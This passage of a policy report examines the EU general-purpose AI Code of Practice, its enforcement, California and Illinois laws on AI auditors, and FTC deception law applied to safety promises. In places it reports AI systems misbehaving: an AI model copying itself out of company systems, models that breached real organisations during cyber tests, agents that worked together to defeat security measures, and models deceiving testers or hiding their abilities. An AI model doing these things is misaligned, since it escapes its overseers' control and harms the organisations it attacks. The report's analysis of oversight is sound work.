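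Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces the current text of the article, which gives providers of these models four duties. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial tests, in which testers try to make it misbehave. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on from attack. The article does not specify which tests to run or how much risk is acceptable.

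### Who wrote the Code

Article 56 of the EU AI Act requires the AI Office to encourage and facilitate codes of practice. The Commission chose independent experts to draft the code for general-purpose models. They took comments from companies, academics and civil society over several rounds and published the code on 10 July 2025. Companies could lobby the drafters and later decline to sign, but they did not write the text.

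Two of the Code's three chapters, on transparency and copyright, apply to all providers of general-purpose models. The third, on safety and security, applies only to the few providers whose models carry systemic risk. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out ten commitments in this third chapter.

### Writing the framework and choosing the risks

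A signatory first writes a Safety and Security Framework, a safety protocol with a prescribed list of contents. It must explain when the company will test a model during development, how the company decides whether a risk is acceptable, which safeguards each level of risk requires, and who is responsible. It must also include an estimate of when the company will build a model that exceeds the highest risk level its models have reached so far. The company approves the framework at least two weeks before it releases the model and does not need the AI Office's approval, but it gives the Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving it.

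The company then identifies the risks. The Code fixes four of them:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions

The company must also look for other systemic risks, under broad headings such as public health and fundamental rights, but it decides which ones its model poses. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) describes considerable tension during the negotiations over whether the fixed list should concentrate on extreme dangers or give fundamental rights equal weight. The four risks on the list mostly reflect the concerns of AI safety researchers, and fundamental rights appear only briefly, under manipulation.

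Even so, companies that sign the Code can no longer choose whether to cover the risks on the list. OpenAI no longer tracks persuasion under its Preparedness Framework, but as a signatory it must set measurable risk levels for harmful manipulation in the framework it writes for Europe.

### Deciding how much risk is acceptable

For each of the four fixed risks, the signatory defines tiers, which work like capability thresholds. The tiers must be measurable and refer to what the model can do, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. The signatory must also leave a safety margin in case its tests underestimate the model or users find a way around its safeguards.

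The Code does not specify where the tiers should lie. One company could set its biological tier at the point where a model helps novices complete 20% more of a laboratory procedure, and another could set it at 60%. Both would have to justify their figures to the AI Office.

A signatory may continue to develop, release or use a model only if it judges the risks acceptable by its own criteria. Otherwise it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment, and if necessary hold back, restrict or recall the model. Unlike OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the Code makes no exception for the conduct of competitors. A company could still try to write such an exception into its acceptance criteria, but it would have to persuade the AI Office that a risk becomes acceptable because a competitor has already taken it.

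### Testing the model

Companies choose their own tests, but the Code sets standards for conducting them. Another team should be able to reproduce the results. Testers need access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, and they must work at least as hard to draw out its abilities as a relevant attacker would. For most risks, Samwald and colleagues consider 20 business days an appropriate minimum for designing, running and analysing the tests.

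Some of the testing lapses that Anthropic reported in 2024 would have violated these standards, but at the time they broke only the company's own policy. A signatory that had the same lapses now would fall short of a commitment it relies on to show that it complies with the law.

Many of the standards refer to the "state of the art", which the Code defines as the forefront of research and practice, beyond what most providers already do. This prevents a company from using an outdated test merely because its own framework names it. But the field is young, so experts may disagree about where the forefront is, and a company under investigation could probably find an expert who supports its choice.

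### Independent evaluators and the two exceptions

With two exceptions, a signatory must also let qualified outsiders test the model before release. These testers must be financially and operationally independent of the company, which must give them adequate time, information and access.

A company does not need outside evaluators if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier reference model. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk, and the company must know of no difference that would make it materially more dangerous. This spares companies a full outside evaluation for every small update. But the company makes the comparison itself, and benchmark scores may not reveal some dangerous tendencies, such as deceiving testers.

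The other exception applies if the company looks for qualified evaluators early, for instance through a public call that stays open for 20 business days, and finds none. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. Few organisations can test frontier models to this standard, and developers now release new models within weeks of each other, so companies may have reason to use this exception more often than the drafters hoped. A company that relies on either exception must explain why in its report to the AI Office.

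After release, the company must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe or safer. The company may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the Code's rules of conduct, and it can normally delay publication of their findings by no more than 30 business days. These terms are better than those METR had for its October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report, because Anthropic could have vetoed that review. The protection covers tests of the model, but the Code calls for outside assurance of the framework only "as appropriate".

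### Safeguards and security

The company chooses its safeguards against misuse and misbehaviour. The Code suggests several, such as filtering the training data, monitoring what users ask for and releasing the model to vetted users first. The safeguards must hold up against people who try to defeat them.

The rules on security are more specific. Every signatory must at least protect its model against a non-state group comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the attack. It must also guard against insiders, including an AI model trying to copy itself out of the company's systems. An appendix lists measures such as encryption, a register of every copy of the model weights and background checks on staff. A signatory may replace any of these measures with an alternative that achieves the same purpose.

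This minimum is far below the protection against state hackers that Anthropic suggests for the most dangerous models. A signatory must set a higher security goal if it expects stronger attackers, but it decides which attackers to expect. Models are exempt if anyone can already download a more capable one, because a thief would gain little by stealing them.

The Code also requires signatories to assign responsibility for systemic risk within the company. A signatory can do this by giving a board committee oversight of the risk and assigning the monitoring to an executive who does not also run research or product development. It also needs someone to assure the board that the process works. Under these rules, the chief executive of a company like OpenAI would still make the final decision on a release, but the people who want a release would find it harder to control the evidence about its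 risks.

### Reporting to the AI Office

A signatory must give the AI Office a Model Report by the time it releases a model. The report contains the evaluation results, the safeguards and their limits, a detailed case for why the remaining risk is acceptable, and the conditions under which that case would no longer hold. It must include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can interpret the scores themselves. It must also outline the company's plans for developing the model over the next six months.

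The AI Office may let a company acting in good faith deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if the company sends an interim version without delay. In either case, the company can release the model before any official has finished reading the report. The company must update the report when new facts undermine its case, and normally every six months for its most capable models.

The public sees much less than regulators do, because signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove sensitive commercial information. EU regulators receive more than their counterparts in California, but California's SB 53 gives the public a firmer right to see a company's framework.

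The Code's deadlines for reporting serious incidents depend on the harm. After learning that its model was involved, a company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. The theft of model weights counts as a cybersecurity breach even if nobody is hurt, unlike in California. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face would probably have counted as well, because the category includes cyberattacks.

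### Changing the framework

A signatory must reassess its framework at least every 12 months, and sooner if a serious incident or a change in its models casts doubt on it. The company must check whether the framework is still adequate and whether it has complied, and record any lapses and the reasons for them. Anthropic did something similar voluntarily in 2024, when it reviewed its first year under its Responsible Scaling Policy. The Code does not require companies to publish these assessments, so outsiders may learn less from them than they did from Anthropic's.

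The company writes and approves changes to its framework. It must then send the new version to the AI Office within five business days and explain what it changed and why. It does not need permission to relax a safeguard, but the framework must remain at least state of the art. An official who thinks a revision falls short of that standard can challenge it, whereas SB 53 requires only that the company publish the change and its reasons.

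### What a signatory gains

Article 55 grants a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must treat a company as compliant unless they can show otherwise. It grants this only to companies that comply with a European harmonised standard, a technical standard that the Commission requests from Europe's official standards bodies. When the Code appeared, the Commission had not requested one for these models. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) and *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* therefore overstate the benefit of signing when they state that compliance with the Code gives providers the presumption.

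Technology's Legal Edge's *European Union publishes its general purpose AI code of practice* (2025) correctly notes that signatories get no such presumption. The Code's own statement of objectives also rules out treating adherence as conclusive evidence of compliance. A provider has these options:

| Route | What the provider must show | What it gains |
|---|---|---|
| Harmonised standard, once one exists | That it complies with the standard | A presumption of conformity for the duties the standard covers |
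| Code of Practice | That it carries out the Code's commitments | An accepted way to demonstrate compliance, without a presumption |
| Other means | What it does instead, and why that is adequate | Freedom to choose its methods, if the Commission finds them adequate |

Signing still has practical advantages. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have accepted the Code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, so a signatory does not have to defend its whole approach. BCLP's *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline* explains that the Commission will focus on whether signatories follow the Code. *The AI Act’s GPAI Code* adds that the Commission considers commitments under a code when setting fines.

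A company that does not sign the Code must tell the AI Office how it intends to comply with the law and argue that its methods are adequate. It can use its existing safety protocol, but the Commission may find the protocol too weak.

During the first year, the AI Office would also treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith, and would help them to comply. Digital Watch's *GPAI Code of Practice creates legal uncertainty for non-signatories* reports a warning from lawyers at William Fry that this would create a two-tier system and expose non-signatories to immediate legal risk. The difference was probably smaller than this warning suggests, because the Commission could not fine any provider under these rules before 2 August 2026. Since then, it has promised to enforce all the obligations in full against both groups.

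### Who signed and who refused

In September 2026, the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies as signatories of the whole Code. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, as well as many smaller companies whose models are probably not advanced enough for the safety chapter to apply. DeepSeek was not listed.

Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the Code, as PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reported. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. He also thought it would hold back the development of frontier models in Europe and hurt European companies that wanted to build on them. Meta must still show the Commission by other means that it complies with Article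 55 if it offers a model with systemic risk in the EU, even if the model is free to download.

xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It said at the time that it supported AI safety but regarded the rest as harmful to innovation and the copyright rules as overreach. The Commission accepted the partial signature, and xAI must show in some other way that it meets its transparency and copyright duties. The two refusals therefore concern different things.

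Signing the Code is weak evidence of how careful a company is. Mistral signed the whole Code and xAI signed the safety chapter, but both failed the Future of Life Institute's 2026 assessment.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it can demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, require a company to reduce a risk, and impose fines. A Commission spokesman said the office could also restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

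The first requests for information followed within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set concerned security, independent external evaluations and monitoring models after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. Another set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

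The questions about external evaluations matter because companies decide for themselves whether one of the Code's exceptions applies. If a company's answers are inadequate, the AI Office can run its own evaluation of the model. It can also fine the company for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

The requests followed a summer of serious incidents. Besides OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had breached real organisations during cybersecurity tests. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) explains that a configuration error had left the supposedly isolated test environments connected to the internet. The Commission's spokesman said it was high time for providers to get their most advanced models under control. He also said that the Commission was building its own secure test environments and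 was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them. Until these environments are ready, the Commission will depend heavily on what companies and their evaluators report.

A provider's employees and contractors can report a breach to the AI Office anonymously through a secure inbox. Companies that build products on someone else's model can file a complaint if they suspect that its provider has broken the rules. But the public complaints tool does not cover model providers' duties, so a watchdog such as the Midas Project could not use it for the kind of complaint it made in California about GPT-5.3-Codex.

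### Fines and dates

The maximum fine for a provider of a general-purpose model is €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Once turnover passes €500 million, the maximum fine grows with it, so even the largest developers have a financial reason to comply.

If releasing a model early raised a company's revenue by 10%, the company would need about 110 days of that extra revenue to cover the maximum fine (0.03 × 365 ÷ 0.10), whether its annual revenue was €1 billion or €20 billion. If it saw only a one-in-five chance of such a fine, the break-even point would fall to about 22 days. Under SB 53, a company with $20 billion in revenue would recover the maximum fine for one violation in less than five hours. The Commission may well fine companies much less than the maximum, but it can impose much larger fines than SB 53 allows.

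An order to stop using an AI system may deter companies more than a fine. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that he expected corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year. He said that having to stop using a system until it complied could hurt a business more than a single penalty.

Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Newer models get no extra time. The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments that the EU adopted in 2026, postponed other parts of the Act but did not delay the start of enforcement against model providers.

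The main postponement concerns high-risk AI systems, such as tools that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. The Act relies on internal procedures here too. Makers of most systems in these areas will assess their own compliance and sign a declaration of conformity. Some biometric systems, and many systems in regulated products such as medical devices, will need an outside assessor. Unlike frontier developers, makers of high-risk systems work from a fairly detailed list of requirements in the Act itself, covering risk management, data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. These rules will now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

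### Whether the Code demands too much or too little

Meta's complaint that the Code exceeds the Act has some basis in the text. Article 55 requires evaluations but does not mention outside evaluators, free access for researchers or forecasts of when a company will reach its next risk tier. The Act's preamble refers to independent testing only as one option. A company could reasonably say that it had complied with the law as the legislature wrote it and that a group of experts had then added further requirements.

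The usual reply is that the Code is voluntary. It is, but the Commission decides whether a non-signatory's methods are adequate and will be tempted to judge them by the Code. If it rejected every alternative that lacked, say, external evaluation, the Code would become compulsory in practice. A better reply is that a duty to use state-of-the-art methods has to mean something specific, and much of the Code resembles what leading developers were already doing. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares the safety measures in the Code's third draft with developers' voluntary practices. OpenAI, for example, already tested versions of its models that rarely refuse requests. For companies like that, the main new burden is having to justify their choices to a regulator.

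Other critics think the Code gives companies too much freedom to assess themselves. A signatory sets its own risk tiers, chooses the tests and decides whether the result is acceptable. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) argues that the Code gives too little guidance on how to turn its requirements into effective risk management. Precise guidance might have helped smaller developers most, since they have fewer specialists to work out the details, but it would also have become outdated quickly.

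The AI Office can overrule a company's judgement, which no official can do under SB 53. It does not have to prove that the company broke its own framework, because the duty to mitigate systemic risk comes from the AI Act. But it will usually act after a model's release, when the model may already have millions of users. If the company has published the weights, a recall cannot retrieve copies already downloaded.

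The criticism about self-grading therefore seems the more serious one. A company that finds the Code excessive can propose something else, but the public has no alternative if the AI Office accepts a poor assessment. Much depends on the AI Office's staff and on political support, as interface's *From Code to Compliance* pointed out when the Code appeared. That support was already uncertain. EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service, noted that the Commission had turned to cutting red tape and closing Europe's innovation gap with its competitors. Enforcement could also strain relations with the large American developers, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) observes. The hardest test of the AI Office's independence will be telling one of them that a risk the company has accepted is too high.

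## Independent audits of a company's own controls

The European Commission will depend for some time on what developers and their evaluators tell it. California's officials have even less information, because SB 53 gives the state no power to inspect developers. In 2026, Illinois and California passed laws on private auditors, who could inspect companies on the public's behalf. The benefit to the public depends on what those auditors must check and who reads their findings.

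### What an auditor can test

An auditor can check whether a safety protocol complies with the law, whether the company followed the protocol, and whether the controls it describes reduce the risk. A company can pass any one of these checks and fail the others.

A company's safety protocol might forbid employees from opening a model's weights without a colleague's approval. An auditor can read the protocol and confirm that it covers weight security, as SB 53 requires, in an afternoon and with little technical skill.

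The auditor checks the company's conduct by comparing the log of who opened the weights with the record of approvals. If the log is long, the auditor will probably take a sample, which needs to be large enough to catch missing approvals. If 1% of the entries lack an approval, a random sample of 100 would miss all of them about 37% of the time (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37), and a sample of 300 about 5% of the time. Release decisions are rare enough for the auditor to examine every one.

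To judge whether a control on access to model weights reduces risk, an auditor has to find out whether it would stop a thief. Even with the control in place, colleagues may approve every access request within seconds, or an administrator may be able to switch off the log. The auditor could hire skilled attackers to try to steal a decoy file stored with the weights, a test that a company might fail even if it had followed its protocol perfectly.

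An auditor can easily confirm that a company ran the tests for dangerous abilities named in its protocol, such as a biology test, and ran them on time. Judging whether those tests would have revealed a dangerous ability is much harder, and may take weeks of work on a version of the model with few safeguards.

Legislators have mostly asked for the easier checks:

| Measure | Does the document meet the law? | Did the company follow it? | Do the controls reduce risk? |
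|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | No audit required | No audit required | No audit required |
| Illinois SB 315, from 2028 | Probably, as part of checking compliance | Yes, every year | Only as far as the company's framework promises it |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Only if the company has an audit | Only if the company has an audit | Only if the company asks for it |
| California's November 2026 proposals | Yes, against state standards | Yes, through continuing checks | Yes, with tests based on state standards |

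California came close to requiring audits twice before. The vetoed SB 1047 would have required an outside auditor to check each year whether a developer complied with the bill, including its duty of reasonable care, so the auditor would almost certainly have had to judge the safeguards themselves. The attorney general could have requested the unredacted report, according to the bill summary on LegiPlex. SB 53 originally included independent audits starting in 2030, but its supporters dropped them to reduce opposition, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

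### Illinois: a yearly check on compliance

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but large frontier developers do not need audits until 1 January 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Most of the act follows California's and New York's laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists the main additions as the audits, stronger internal channels for whistleblowers, and a ban on local governments making their own AI rules.

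The act has rules on the auditor's access to the company and on how the company reports, keeps and publishes the audit results, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The White House accord also calls for an outside auditor but has no rules on any of these points.

The law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the act as a move from self-reporting to independent verification. That is fair, but the verification is limited. Companies must implement their own frameworks, and a third party reports each year on whether they do, according to Ya Libnan's *Newsom’s big AI swings put 2028 in focus* (2026), a repost of an Axios story. A developer that promised only "appropriate" safeguards would easily pass. Audits may even give companies more reason to write vague promises, because auditors will now check whether they keep the precise ones.

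Such an audit would have settled part of the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. An auditor with inside access to OpenAI could have established whether the disputed safeguards were in place at release, which the Midas Project could only infer from public documents. But the auditor would still have had to decide what OpenAI's ambiguous sentence required, with OpenAI as its client.

A yearly audit can also come too late, because the company may have replaced the model by the time an auditor reports a missing safeguard. A bill in the Massachusetts Senate would address both problems by requiring independent evaluations of the models themselves every four months. In September 2026 Anthropic backed that bill and OpenAI backed a narrower version, according to Ya Libnan.

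### California: who may call themselves an auditor

On 9 September 2026, California Governor Newsom signed AB 1405, which regulates AI auditors, and SB 813, which creates an optional credential for those with more expertise. Neither law requires any developer to have an audit, and SB 813 states this explicitly.

Both acts concern "covered" audits, which assess the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. Earlier drafts of SB 813 were more ambitious. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813*, one version also counted an assessment against an "advanced safety standard", which could have gone beyond what the law required. Under another version, included in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), auditors would have assessed whether the model met minimum requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security.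 The final definition refers to the company's controls instead of the model. Auditors can examine controls with familiar methods, but a model can be dangerous even when the company's paperwork is in order.

From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a covered audit in California without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency. Mondaq lists the main conditions. The auditor must have no financial, business or other interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity, and it may not evaluate its own earlier work. It may not assign anyone who, within the previous 12 months, had material responsibility at the company for the subject of the audit. It must keep its reports and supporting documents for at least ten years.

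Each report must state the audit's scope, results and limitations, how the company should fix any deficiencies, and whether the company followed its own safety standards. The auditor signs and dates a statement of compliance. The agency can investigate violations, remove an auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general.

An auditor can then apply to become an independent verification organization, or IVO. The agency will expect an IVO to have shown that it can assess an AI system's risks and choose suitable methods for doing so, skills it needs to judge whether controls work. The IVO must not depend on the audited company for its operations or management, and the company must not control its conclusions. The agency can suspend or end the designation for reasons including conflicts of interest, poor documentation, misleading reports and cybersecurity lapses, but it still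 has to write the procedures for doing so.

The Illinois and California laws are poorly coordinated. Illinois requires audits, but California is the first state to regulate who may conduct them, according to Mondaq. Developers must start the Illinois audits a year before auditors have to register in California. California's rules also appear to cover only audits required by California law, so an auditor could probably audit a San Francisco developer under Illinois law without registering in either state.

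### Executive Order N-9-26 and the November proposals

Nine days after signing the two acts, California Governor Newsom decided they would take effect too slowly. In the preamble to *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), he cited apparent attempts to use AI products to make biological weapons, and AI agents that had worked, sometimes together, to defeat companies' security measures.

SB 813 had given the agency until 1 January 2028 to publish its requirements for IVOs. The order brought that forward to 1 May 2027. Sources give different deadlines for the auditor registry. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* gives 1 December 2027, while Mondaq gives 1 May in one passage and 1 December in its list of deadlines. December is more likely, since both sources include it.

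The order also gave officials and outside experts until 16 November 2026 to recommend changes to the law. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight* (2026) lists what they had to consider, including whether to require companies to host an IVO inside their laboratories or have one verify their frameworks and risk assessments. It also mentions having independent third parties write the safety plans instead of the companies.

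The Government Operations Agency wrote the resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, after consulting the state's disaster agency and four experts: Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. It mainly recommends that the state, rather than the companies, set baseline standards, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Independent testing would be compulsory throughout training, development and deployment.

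Licensed IVOs would turn the state's standards into test procedures and continually assess developers, with enough access to their models to do so. They would send regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays an Anadolu Agency report. This would go well beyond both existing laws, because a company could no longer pass just by keeping modest promises.

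The report also recommends that companies disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI research, which could help settle disputes like the one over Anthropic's research threshold. Developers would have 48 hours, instead of 15 days, to report a critical safety incident. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) adds that contractors and former employees would gain whistleblower protection.

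None of this is law yet. On 23 November Newsom said he wanted the legislature to pass the drafted bills within 30 days, before he leaves office (Saxena, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). On 1 December he said he would issue another executive order the following week, so that agencies could start preparing for laws he hoped would pass within months. Wolffe (2026), in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*, thought it more likely that Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, would decide whether to call a special session, because a new legislature takes office on 7 December. Becerra has promised to put independent verification into law, but has called the report only a starting point.

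### The federal proposal

Congress has also considered compulsory audits. The draft Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act, which draws on it, would have licensed verifiers audit developers every six months and would enforce this requirement with penalties. Neither had become law by early December 2026.

Six months is still a long time in this industry, but it would be half the longest wait for a finding in Illinois. A federal licence might also suit the field better than state credentials, because so few organisations can test frontier models that making each one qualify separately in California, Illinois and any state that follows would be wasteful. The drawback is that a poor federal standard would affect the whole country, whereas other states can still improve on one state's weak standard.

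### Paying the auditor

SB 813 lets an IVO accept payment from the company it assesses, at reasonable market rates, but forbids any fee that depends on the result. This rules out the most direct conflict of interest, though the auditor still has an incentive to please a company that could hire it again.

Suppose an auditor charges $1 million a year and expects to keep a client for another five years. If an honest but harsh report makes the client 20 percentage points more likely to leave, it costs the auditor an expected $1 million (0.2 × 5 × $1 million). This creates pressure to soften the report, even if the fee for this year's audit is fixed. The pressure is probably greater in an industry with few large clients.

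Refusing fees, as METR does, solves only part of the problem. Rif Saurous, a METR staff member, told a California Senate hearing that auditors were "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories, because they depend on the laboratories' willingness to work with them again. METR's investigation of the break-in at Hugging Face used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026), and OpenAI provided it free. The investigators also relied on a model from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack. None of this shows that METR softened its findings, but a smaller or less principled auditor would find it hard to offend a company that supplied its tools.

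The November report suggests that California consider having officials assign auditors to companies. A developer would still pay for its audit but could no longer reward a lenient auditor with more work. This seems the most promising answer to the problem, provided that the officials know enough to match the auditor to the job. An agency that took the next name on a list could assign an accounting firm to examine tests for biological weapons.

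### Access and expertise

When METR reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report, it worked only from the company's own text. An IVO based permanently in the laboratory could look at records before anyone had prepared them for review, and might hear from staff about problems that no document mentions. But it might also come to see the staff as colleagues, which could make it less independent.

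California's proposed rules for data brokers, companies that trade in personal information, address how much evidence an auditor needs. Auditors would have to test the systems that delete people's data and interview the staff responsible. Their findings could not rest mainly on management's word or the existence of a policy, according to Hunton's *CalPrivacy Opens Public Comment Period on Proposed Data Broker Updates*. An executive would also have to certify, under penalty of perjury, that nobody had tried to influence the audit. Auditors of AI companies could use the same rules with few changes.

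Wider access also creates a security risk, because an auditor that can reach several developers' models and security plans is an attractive target for state hackers and probably has weaker defences than the developers do. This is a good reason for the agency to treat cybersecurity lapses as grounds for suspending an IVO, and perhaps for auditors to work on the company's own machines.

The shortage of experts is harder to fix by statute. Many of the people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them, and AB 1405's 12-month rule bars recent employees from auditing their own work. The ban on reviewing one's own earlier work may also exclude some evaluators, since a firm that helped a developer test a model before release probably cannot later audit that testing. Both rules are sensible, but they further reduce the already small number of available experts.

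Accountants could do part of this work. AB 1405 treats licensed accountants in good standing as meeting some of its independence and reporting requirements. They are used to checking whether a firm followed its procedures and could compare approvals with access logs, but few could tell whether a model was hiding its abilities during a test.

### Tests without an agreed standard

AI auditors have far fewer published standards to work from than financial auditors, who can compare a company's accounts with accounting rules. Under SB 813, an applicant for IVO status proposes its own benchmarks, metrics and methods, and the agency decides whether to accept them. Two IVOs could therefore test the same model differently and reach different conclusions, and a developer could hire the one whose tests it expects to pass.

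The agency must take existing standards into account and set up working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing developers. The engineers know which tests are practical, but they may prefer tests their own models already pass. As far as practicable, the agency must also let companies reuse earlier audits that meet substantially similar requirements. This saves money, but an audit designed for ordinary corporate data security provides little evidence about whether a model would help someone make a weapon.

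It is not clear that California should settle on one test now. A fixed benchmark makes companies easier to compare, but developers can train for it, and it may soon be so easy that it no longer distinguishes between models. Several auditors using different methods could find more problems. A workable compromise would be to set the standard of evidence and leave the choice of tests open, as the European Code does for model evaluations.

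### Using a clean audit as a shield

Early versions of SB 813 would have let private bodies certify AI models and given developers civil immunity for harm caused by certified models, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). An injured person would have lost the case because a private firm had approved the model beforehand. Certifiers would have competed to sell developers protection from lawsuits, giving developers a reason to choose the most lenient one.

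Lawmakers then weakened the reward. A later version would have presumed that a certified model's developer had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person proved otherwise. The final act drops that presumption too. In a lawsuit over harm, an audit that followed a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

Mondaq tells companies that an audit may therefore count as a mitigating factor. The wording supports that reading, but it could also help an injured person if the audit identified a weakness that the company ignored. The provision refers only to whether an audit took place, so courts will have to decide how much a particular finding should count.

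A careful court would ask what the auditor tested, because giving too much weight to evidence that a developer followed its own framework would give companies a reason to order narrow audits of modest promises. But if courts give that evidence no weight, a developer gains nothing in court from an audit that might expose its faults, and SB 813 does not require an audit.

### Who should receive the findings

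The main arguments for private verifiers are their skill and flexibility. They can pay more than a state agency, hire quickly and try new tests without waiting for a legislature. If one performs badly, the state can withdraw its credential and let others take over. The troubles of CAISI, the federal testing unit, also show the danger of relying on a single public body. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed SB 813 and AB 1405, which makes cooperation more likely, although companies can be expected to like a system that lets them decide whether to be audited.

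A public agency has two advantages over any private auditing firm. A developer cannot dismiss it, and it can compare what auditors find at different companies. If three developers have the same weakness in their monitoring, each one's auditor may regard it as an isolated fault. The agency could see the pattern and warn the rest of the industry.

SB 813 requires IVOs to report every year to the agency and the legislature on their methods, funding and governance. It does not require an IVO to tell the state that a particular company failed, even if the company releases a model after the IVO has told it about a serious weakness.

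The November proposals would close that gap by sending unredacted findings to regulators, while leaving the technical work to private testers. This is better than regulators or testers working alone, but only if the agency employs people who can understand the findings. The agency would also need the power to act, and under the proposals officials could order a developer to halt a model if there was compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of it. The order would take effect immediately, and the developer could ask a court to suspend it.

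## How consumer-protection and liability law treat safety promises

California's officials cannot yet order a developer to halt a dangerous model, but on 16 November 2026 the state's attorney general sued OpenAI under laws much older than the technology.

Consumer-protection and liability law can give a voluntary safety promise legal force without any AI statute. A consumer authority can treat a company's misleading public claims about its safeguards as deception. If someone gets hurt, a court can use the company's safety protocol as evidence of the care the company should have taken.

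### When a safety promise is deceptive

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the ban, set out its test for deception in a 1983 policy statement. It has to show three things:

- The company made a statement, left something out or did something that was likely to mislead.
- Consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances would be misled.
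- The point was material, meaning that it was likely to affect what consumers chose or did.

The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone, or that anyone fell for the claim.

American privacy law grew largely out of this test. Companies published privacy policies, often by choice, and the FTC brought cases when their conduct did not match. In 2014, for example, Snapchat settled charges that it had promised users their messages would disappear when recipients could easily keep them. A company that publishes a safety protocol runs a similar risk, but its promises are harder to judge.

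OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires the company to have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before it releases a model with High capability. Someone with access to OpenAI's records could establish whether the safeguards were running on the day of release, but OpenAI's leadership judges whether they reduced the risk "sufficiently". The FTC could still challenge that judgement if OpenAI had no reasonable basis for it.

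The rule is also a promise about the future, and a company does not deceive anyone merely by changing its mind later. But while the rule stays on OpenAI's website, readers will reasonably take it to describe how the company works now. If OpenAI released a High model without the safeguards and left the text unchanged, it would be misleading them from that day.

Small changes of wording make a large difference. These invented examples all concern the same safeguards:

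| Wording | Type of statement | What the FTC would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| "We monitor every test of our most capable models" | Present fact | Some tests went unmonitored |
| "We will not release a High model without safeguards" | Promise | The company released one anyway while the promise stood, or never meant to keep it |
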